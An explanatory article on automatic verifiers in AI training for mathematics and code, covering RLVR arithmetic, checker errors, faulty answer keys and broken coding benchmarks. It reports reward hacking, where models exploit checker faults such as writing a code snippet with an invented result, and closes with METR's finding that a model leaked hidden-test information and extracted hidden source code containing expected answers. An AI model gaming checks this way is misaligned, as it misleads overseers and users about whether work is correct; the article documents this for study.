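# Automatic verifiers and the limits of AI progress in mathematics and code

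## What a verifier is and what is claimed to depend on it

An automatic verifier is a program that takes a proposed solution to a problem and reports whether it is right, or how good it is. Compilers, test suites and proof checkers are examples, and all predate large language models. In the 2020s, AI developers began using such programs at scale to train models and to sort good output from bad. AI systems have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where these checks are unusually plentiful. Many researchers believe the checks explain the faster improvement. If so, progress should be slow wherever nobody can write a fast and reliable check. That would include much of mathematics, because a computer can quickly compare a number with an answer key but cannot check a forty-page argument in ordinary English that way.

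How much of this is true depends on what counts as a check, and on which part of the work needs one.

### Cheap checks and faithful checks

In the broad sense, a verifier is any procedure, carried out by a program or a person, that assesses whether, or how well, a candidate solution meets the task. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers judge robot behaviour, represents a verifier as a function that takes a context and a candidate and returns a score. For a mathematics problem, the context is the question, the candidate might be a number or a proof, and the score can be a yes or no.

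A verifier is efficient if it takes little work compared with finding a solution and can run many times. The verifiers in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, are small programs that each test whether a proposed object refutes one particular mathematical statement. The median check takes 132 milliseconds, and at that rate one processor could run about 650,000 a day.

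A verifier is faithful if its verdicts agree with what the person who set the task intended. It can fail in two directions: a false acceptance passes a wrong candidate, and a false rejection fails a right one. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that rejects everything never commits a false acceptance. Estimating them takes a better judge to compare against. In the counterexample work a language model had written the checking programs, so the researchers had good reason to be suspicious of them. They drew 177 objects that their models had proposed, 101 that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and one author with graduate training in the subject judged them independently. Wherever the expert rejects an object from the accepted pile, that is a false acceptance; a good object in the rejected pile is a false rejection. (This takes the expert to be right, which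 is usually the best anyone can do.)

False acceptances matter more than their rate suggests when a system makes many attempts. Suppose that one candidate in a million is correct and that the verifier passes one wrong candidate in ten thousand. In a million attempts, it will accept about one right answer and a hundred wrong ones, with nothing to tell them apart. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar therefore ask for more than low resource use and sound verdicts. A model that has trained against the verifier must still be unable to earn reward for false claims.

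They also use a simple model to calculate how much an unfaithful verifier reduces the gain from searching. They draw *N* candidates, keep the one with the highest score, and assume that score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The expected gain in quality is then *ρ* times the gain from a perfect verifier, so a correlation of one half halves the benefit of searching, however large *N* is. The exact figure does not carry over to real verifiers, as their own tests showed, because real mistakes have a pattern that a search can find.

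### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Checking a finished sudoku means reading its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while solving it may take an hour. Similarly, finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If a number has six hundred digits and two large prime factors, a computer can still multiply the factors in an instant, but no published method for ordinary computers can find them in a reasonable time.

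NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in time polynomial in the problem's size. P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can also solve every such problem in polynomial time. Most specialists expect the answer to be no.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be turned into a crude solver by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the gap between checking an answer and finding one is the amount of search required. A language model helps because its guesses are much better than random ones.

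Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. It is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether a number has exactly two prime factors when given only the number. Checking becomes easy if the factors are supplied too. A mathematical proof helps in the same way, since the claim that a theorem is true gives a checker nothing to work on by itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that checking can also be harder when a question has many correct answers, because the solver can pick an easy one but the checker has to handle any answer submitted, including borderline cases.

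### Wei's "verifier's law"

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei based a forecast on this asymmetry in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He wrote that the ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and predicted that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

He lists five conditions for an easily verified task. Each check should take no more than a few seconds, and many checks should be able to run at once. Everyone should agree on what a good solution is, and the verdict should match the solution's quality as closely as possible. The reward should also be continuous, which means that it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His example of a task that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can test for overlaps,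 and the size of the outer hexagon ranks any two arrangements. He says the law holds because a neural network learns through small corrections, and these conditions give it a great many of them, each with plenty of information.

Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier. Marking a competition answer is trivial with the answer key at hand. Reading somebody's code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases does most of the checking in moments. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the marking of "name a Dutch soccer player" but doesn't finish the job, because a correct answer may be missing from the list. In all these cases, somebody does work in advance that can be reused for thousands of attempts. This is worthwhile for a textbook exercise, but for an open problem there is often nobody who could write the key.

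The law has some weaknesses. Wei supports it by noting that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks (standard test sets) that researchers have proposed, and that these are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark that doesn't meet most of his conditions would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include hardly any hard-to-verify tasks, so they cannot show that verifiability made the difference. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so when AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can always say that the task was impossible.

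Alperen Keles, who writes about programming and verification, challenges this claim with the example of factorisation. Checking an answer is perfectly accurate and takes almost no computation, but the check doesn't show how far off a wrong guess was, so a model learns little from repeated attempts. (He overstates the case when he suggests that no known method does essentially better than brute force. Modern sieve methods are far faster than trial division, though still too slow for the largest numbers.) He amends the claim to say that the limit lies in verifiable *progress*. This makes continuous reward, which is one of several conditions on Wei's list, close to a requirement. It also suggests judging a check by how much information it gives, as well as by its accuracy and the computation it needs.

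### Six kinds of check

| Kind of check | Cost | Faithfulness | Richness of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Almost nothing per attempt, once someone has found the answers | High for short final answers; ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes | Right or wrong |
| Tests (running a program on chosen inputs) | Usually seconds per attempt; writing good tests takes labour | Limited to the inputs tried; a wrong program can pass | Pass or fail for each test, often with an error message |
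| Scoring program | From a fraction of a second to hours | Exact for the quantity it computes, which may only approximate the aim | A number, so near misses can rank above hopeless attempts |
| Proof kernel | Usually modest computing time; putting the mathematics into formal language is the expensive part | Very high for the formal statement; whether that statement matches the intended theorem is a separate matter | Accept or reject, with the place of an error; little sign of how near a proof is to completion |
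| Learned grader | One or more runs of a model | Variable, and a model in training can exploit its mistakes | A score, and written criticism if wanted |
| Human reader | Hours of skilled work or far more | Closest to what people intended, though readers miss errors and disagree | Explanations, objections and suggested repairs |

A proof kernel is the small program, inside a proof assistant such as Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof. A learned grader is a model trained or prompted to judge solutions. The categories overlap a little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hybrids that run tests on a program first and then ask a model about its style or safety. Even checking against an answer key can require a model when the answers are formulas, since two correct formulas may look nothing alike. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a model to decide whether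 they match.

The time and computation needed for a check also vary within a row, most of all for scoring programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares two Google DeepMind systems that search for good programs by scoring them. In FunSearch, each scoring run must finish within about twenty minutes on one processor, while in its successor, AlphaEvolve, scoring can take hours on many machines. Feedback also depends partly on engineering. A kernel's verdict is unambiguous, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) stresses that a model benefits only if the software around the checker shows it the errors and the unfinished parts of the proof in usable detail.

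Wan and colleagues find a consistent trade-off in robotics, where the easier a verdict is to get, the less a high score proves about the task. Answer keys and proof kernels seem to avoid this trade-off on each attempt, since their verdicts are both easy to get and faithful. But someone still has to know the answer beforehand or state the problem formally, which is most of the work for much of mathematics.

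### The training, search and acceptance claims

Wei's law is about training. It is separate from the claim that AI cannot discover anything without a checker, and from the claim that AI's discoveries are worthless until something has checked them. These claims are easy to confuse, but different evidence bears on each.

The *training claim* is that models improve at a task only where a machine can score their attempts during training. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has made a well-known argument of this kind, quoted in Willison (2025), that a neural network can in effect practise a verifiable task, provided that it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive a reward for them. "Only" makes the training claim stronger than Wei's "proportional". Clear improvement at a kind of task on which nothing had scored the model's attempts would count against it. Such a case is hard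 to identify because models also learn a great deal by imitating human text, without any scoring, so the claim has to concern gains beyond imitation. Skill may also carry over from scored tasks to unscored ones. The claim is much weaker if a fallible learned grader counts as a machine that scores than if only keys, tests, scoring programs and kernels count.

The *search claim* is that a system needs an automatic check while it looks for a solution to a new problem. To separate this from training, Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task that includes tests, from those where only related problems have one, such as old competition questions with known answers. A model can train on the old questions and then face a new one that has no answer key. If it solves the new one without running a checker, the search claim is false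 for that problem, however the model was trained. Cases where a model rereads its own argument or, as Kim suggests, invents checks for parts of the problem as it goes are harder to judge, because a finished proof does not show what was running during the search.

The *acceptance claim* is that a finished result is useful only once something reliable has checked it. In *AI for software engineering* (2025), Bertrand Meyer holds that programs are useful only if they are correct or very nearly so. Keles argues in an earlier post that programmers who have a model write their code must still do some checking themselves. If the model also writes the tests, they have to check the tests instead of the code, because those tests mean little until a person has confirmed that they match the intention. Martin Monperrus has the same worry about research papers, which a model can produce in minutes but which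 take a reviewer hours to assess.

Useful results that nobody has checked would count against the acceptance claim, which already looks false in a strict form. Martin Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that for most systems the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving their absence, so most software runs without such a proof. A check needs to be more reliable when an error would do more harm. There is less room for error in mathematics because later theorems rest on earlier ones, but even a flawed proof can contain a useful idea.

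FunSearch needs a verifier in one of these senses but not in another. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) uses it to look for the largest possible cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three distinct vectors add up to zero modulo 3. A language model writes a program that builds a collection, and a second, scoring program runs it, discards anything invalid and counts the vectors. The best programs go back into the model's prompt, and the cycle repeats over about a million samples. The scoring program guides the whole search, and without it the system could not distinguish good guesses from bad ones. But it plays no part in training the model, which stays frozen throughout and was not trained on the cap set problem.

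For a single cap set, the same program can also determine whether to accept the result, because it can test every triple. It cannot test every case when a construction has to work in infinitely many. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for constructions that would work for infinitely many primes, and scored each one on a finite selection of large primes. The scores were enough to guide the search, but the general statement still needed a proof.

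## Training on answers that can be checked automatically

Wei argued that the verifier's law holds because a neural network learns through small corrections, and an easy check can supply many of them. The standard way to supply them to a language model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, the program usually compares the final answer with an answer key. For code, it runs tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the term RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular.

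### One round of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a round into four steps. The model samples a group of attempts at one problem, say eight. The checker scores each attempt, normally with a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail. The training software converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group. Finally, it changes the model's parameters to make each attempt more or less probable, in proportion to its advantage. The usual formula for the advantage comes from a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

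advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Other splits give the following values.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
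|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But when all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from the reward, however much computation the attempts used. The same happens when all eight succeed, but that matters less. Keles's objection about factorisation applies here, because a nearly correct attempt and a hopeless one both score zero.

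RLVR therefore depends on problems that the model already solves some of the time, because the checker can't supply the first correct solution. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. With a success rate of one in ten thousand, the chance is below 0.1%. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero however long training continues. The equations treat each problem in isolation, but a real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on easier problems can enable it to solve a harder one.

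### When the checker makes mistakes

Let *p* be the true success rate on a problem, *a* the false-acceptance rate and *b* the false-rejection rate. A correct attempt earns a reward with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong one earns it with probability *a*. The expected reward is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

The constant *a* drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, because it raises the scores of good and bad attempts equally. This leaves the factor 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

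In the example above, where *p* is 0.25, a perfect checker puts the advantages of correct and wrong attempts 2.31 apart. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the factor is 0.7, and the expected gap shrinks to about 1.57. The model still improves, but more slowly. If the factor is negative, wrong attempts receive higher advantages than correct ones on average, and training makes the model less accurate. Rad and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted scores. Their theory predicts that as long as the factor is positive, checker errors affect how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy.

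Some experiments fit this formula surprisingly well. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and their model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 75.85% with clean rewards. But tolerance for flipped rewards varies a lot between models. A Llama model from Meta collapsed when they flipped 30%, though the formula predicts only slow learning at that rate.

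The formula also assumes that a checker's mistakes are random, but in real checkers they seldom are. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the mistakes follow a pattern. They trained models on sums with several decimal numbers, which a program can always solve correctly, and built specific faults into the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and went on learning. When it accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every attempt was earning a reward by about step 50. The groups then consisted almost entirely of successes, which left the models hardly anything to learn from, as in the last row of the table.

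Their most instructive faulty checker accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then did the arithmetic mostly correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", they learned to write a snippet of code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The false-acceptance rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome well, because the models' outputs changed in response to the fault. Drawing on the wider literature, Gupta and Joshi also find that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it.

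A fault that the model cannot exploit may do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on code tests known to be too lenient with training on stricter ones, and set in advance how large a difference would count as meaningful. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet performance on problems outside the training set differed by less than that. The lenient tests still separated right from wrong on average, which is the condition Rad and colleagues' theory requires. Relying on this would be risky, though, because the same tests might work poorly for a model that is better at finding their gaps.

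### Faults in answer checkers and answer keys

Programs that check answers against a key can reject correct ones. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers on 4,990 correct answers, rewritten in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Any rejection was therefore an error, which could be identified without a human judge. The most lenient checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on about half of the cases.

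With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after a correct formula could be enough to get it rejected. One checker also systematically accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. When the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one. The "close enough" rule in Egashira and colleagues' experiment had the same type of fault, but the tolerance here is so narrow that a model would gain little from it on most problems.

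Xin generated the rewrites by program and did not train any models, so the figures don't show how often a real model's correct answers go unrewarded. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected during such work, which found that 38.5% were correct. Fixing the false rejections raised the trained model's average score from 51.82 to 54.46. This modest gain is consistent with the finding that models can adapt to an overly strict checker.

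A wrong answer key is more serious, because improving the comparison cannot fix it. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Epoch counts errors in problems, so some may not be wrong answers in the key.

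Wrong answer keys are a problem for training on hard problems as well as for tests like FrontierMath. If the key for a problem is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so *b* is 1 and the factor 1 − *a* − *b* is at most zero. Training then reinforces the mistake if the model sometimes gives the answer in the key, and the problem is wasted if it never does. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which researchers took wrong keys from the model's own errors, the worst case for reinforcing mistakes. Compared with clean keys, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked.

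Oddly, a model trained on an answer key with every answer wrong scores less than ten points below one trained on a correct key. Some of the gain from RLVR may therefore have little to do with which answers are right.

### Does RLVR create ability?

A model may score higher after RLVR because it has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts passes the check. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring how many problems the model can solve at all.

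Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of two benchmark problems 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is above 99%, because 256 attempts at each problem will almost certainly include a success. If training then raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, code and visual problems. They compared RLVR-trained models with their *base models*, the same models before that training. The trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems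 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell.

The base models could have guessed some correct answers, since the answers were short numbers and the models had hundreds of attempts. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions that each model could solve. The base model produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for 5 of 6 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition. These samples are small, but the code results are also evidence against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that the solutions were fairly typical of the base model's output. This evidence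 is weak because it comes from only two AIME problems.

Which model is more useful depends on whether a checker is available at the time of solving. Someone who can test 256 attempts automatically may be better off with the base model, which solves more problems at least once in that many attempts, while someone who has to rely on a single answer is much better off with the trained one. A training method can therefore improve a model for ordinary use but make it worse for searching with a good checker.

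One reply is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. They tried 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, which helped slightly but didn't change the outcome. Supporters of prolonged training, of which ProRL is a well-known example, argue that it can extend what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite that work as evidence that training can do this if it is longer and carefully controlled. They also cite studies that reach a more favourable verdict on RLVR by judging the reasoning as well as the answer.

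Cai and colleagues' own experiment is aimed at the groups in which every attempt fails. They first sample 256 attempts per problem to find the problems the model solves rarely or never. They then pick ten problems that the model first solved after little more than 32 attempts and ten that lie just beyond the 256-attempt limit, have a stronger model write solutions, and train the weaker model to imitate them. Finally, they run ordinary GRPO on suitably hard problems. They run the whole cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, plain RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, which agrees with Yue and colleagues, while the new procedure raised it by 9.8 points.

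So training can move the limit with very few worked solutions. But those solutions came from a stronger model, so the result doesn't clearly support either side. Yue and colleagues had already found that *distillation*, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written reasoning, raises the pass@k curve well above the base model's at every *k* they plotted. In their view, new methods come from outside the model, and training with reward makes the model use them reliably. Cai and colleagues' result is compatible with that view. A curriculum that produced a similar gain without any outside solutions would be much stronger evidence against it.

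"Spurious Rewards", which Gupta and Joshi also review, reports experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with random rewards. A random reward has 1 − *a* − *b* = 0, so the theory predicts no learning. Yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for genuine rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

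Researchers have proposed three competing explanations for the gains. One is that the training software limits how far a single update can change the model's probabilities, and this limit may favour habits the model already had, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third group of researchers attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, and thinks the limit on updates is too weak to favour existing habits. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

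Whichever is right, an improvement after RLVR does not by itself show that the checker caused it. Researchers should routinely run a comparison with random rewards, preferably on problems newer than the model. The concern extends well beyond one experiment, because of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, so we can infer little from these studies about the much larger training runs at the leading AI companies.

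### The reasoning behind a rewarded answer

An answer key checks only the final answer, so when that answer is right, GRPO reinforces the whole attempt, including any mistaken steps that didn't lead to a wrong answer. Training might still favor sound reasoning overall, since it leads to right answers more often.

In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this hope with two measurements in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. The first, causal importance, measures whether the model uses its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at successive points, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full text. If cutting makes no difference, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. The second, sufficiency, measures whether the reasoning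 is complete without the question. They delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If the other model gives the same answer both times, the reasoning contained what it needed.

The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 of them, and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 puzzles, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer. On a matrix puzzle, for example, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate matrices. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

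These are small models on puzzles that they can apparently often solve without writing anything down, which is less feasible with a hard mathematics problem. The fault was also easy to repair. When Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate a stronger model's reasoning on as few as 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of training on a set of puzzles where it had been near zero. Adding either measure to the reward also worked, without loss of accuracy. Both repairs add a signal about the reasoning, which an answer key cannot provide. The gap matters more for a model that is supposed to write proofs, because the reasoning is what it has to produce.

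### How far this supports the training claim

The training claim is that models improve at a task *only* where a machine can score their attempts. Most RLVR experiments compare ways of scoring, so they provide much evidence about what makes a score useful but little about whether a model could improve without one. Distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher, is the clearest case of improvement without scoring the student's own attempts, so the claim has to exclude imitation. But the teacher in Yue and colleagues' comparison was DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RLVR, so the student's new ability may well come from the teacher's scored attempts.

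Training can work for a while with a score much less accurate than an answer key. Some researchers replace the key with the model's own majority vote, rewarding an attempt if it agrees with the most common answer in its group. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority and so rightly earned no reward. This kind of training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9 to 40.2, although some suspect the model had already seen those problems. On full-sized training sets, however, every reward that researchers derived from the model's own output eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within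 some 260 steps while the model's measured reward kept rising. In another study, supplying true answers for a well-chosen 20% of the problems was enough to prevent collapse.

The scorer can also be a language model rather than a simple rule. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* deals with answers such as matrices and piecewise functions, which are hard to compare reliably using rules. In 168 cases where a standard rule-based checker disagreed with OpenAI's model o3, human judges sided with o3 94% of the time. The researchers then trained four models on such problems, using a language model to compare each attempt with a reference answer. Average scores on the researchers' own benchmark rose by 7 to 18 points. Scores also rose on competition problems with numerical answers and on multiple-choice science questions, so the skill carried over to other answer formats, which one would not expect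 from a narrow reading of the claim.

All of those tasks still have a short answer that somebody can write down beforehand. The RLVR evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than "only". A model can improve a great deal through scored practice if the score separates right from wrong better than chance, if the model can't easily learn to exploit the score, and if some of its attempts already succeed. The training claim omits the last condition, which may be the hardest to meet in research mathematics. A model can't learn from an automatic check on an open problem until the model produces a correct solution, unless the check can also rank failed attempts.

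## Tests and specifications as checks on code

In programming, the automatic check is usually a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Code that passes the tests works on those inputs but can still fail on others, and most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone could try.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give a short example. One exercise in HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model called CodeGen-6B wrote this:

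```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

Given −1, 2, −4, 5 and 6, the function correctly returns 2, 5 and 6. It passes all of the exercise's own tests because they contain only whole numbers. But `int` cuts off everything after the decimal point, so given 0.5 and 2.7, the function returns 0 and 2, and 0 isn't positive. HumanEval+, an extended version of the tests, includes decimals and exposes the mistake. Other programs that passed the original tests failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

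### Sampling until something passes

With a test suite at hand, the obvious way to get more out of a weak model is to keep asking it for programs until one passes. Suppose that a share *p* of its attempts is right, and that the tests accept every right program and a share *q* of the wrong ones. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability *p*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. All other attempts go in the bin, so the program that finally passes is right with probability

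*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More sampling makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't make the program that passes any more likely to be right. If the tests accept 2% of wrong programs, the formula gives these values:

| Share of attempts that are right | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the accepted program is right |
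|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 98% |
| 5% | 14 | 72% |
| 1% | 34 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 5% |

At the success rate in the last row, the accepted program would be right 99% of the time only if the tests let through no more than about one wrong program in 100,000.

Because real tasks vary in difficulty, a program that passes the tests only after earlier attempts have failed is especially doubtful. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It gets 87% of its attempts right on the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and only 13% right on the hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. These figures imply that a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. That falls to 58% if the second attempt is the first to pass, and to 42% if the third is. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is a hard one,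 and on hard tasks only 37% of the accepted programs are right.

There can therefore be a best number of attempts even when computation is free. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment. They also found that programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, however many attempts they made.

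Those models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model on problems it rarely solves, which is where people most want to use repeated sampling. Improving the results requires a better model, better tests, or another way to choose among the programs that pass.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Tests can also reject correct programs, which makes sampling even less reliable. If the tests in the 5% row rejected half of the correct programs, the chance that an accepted program is correct would fall from 72% to 57%. In a benchmark, false rejections also make models look less capable than they are.

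SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of how well models do real software work. Its 500 problems come from issues that users and developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code and must write a fix. The benchmark then runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests to check that nothing else broke.

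OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description never mentions. For example, one problem is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. One description covers a single bug in the algebra library SymPy, but the developers had fixed three at once and their tests cover all three.

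OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for much of the remaining 19.1%.

GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these, a problem in the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. An overly strict test therefore favours a model that has memorised the original fix over one that works out a different but equally good one. OpenAI stopped reporting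 scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks.

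This time, some tests had the opposite fault and were so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 27.4% of tasks were broken, which is the lower count, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to nearly 8% of the benchmark. It may have written incomplete fixes, guessed what the tests required or remembered the answer, and no one can tell these from good work by the score alone.

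### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also look for ways around the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, saw this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts both as cheating, and detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

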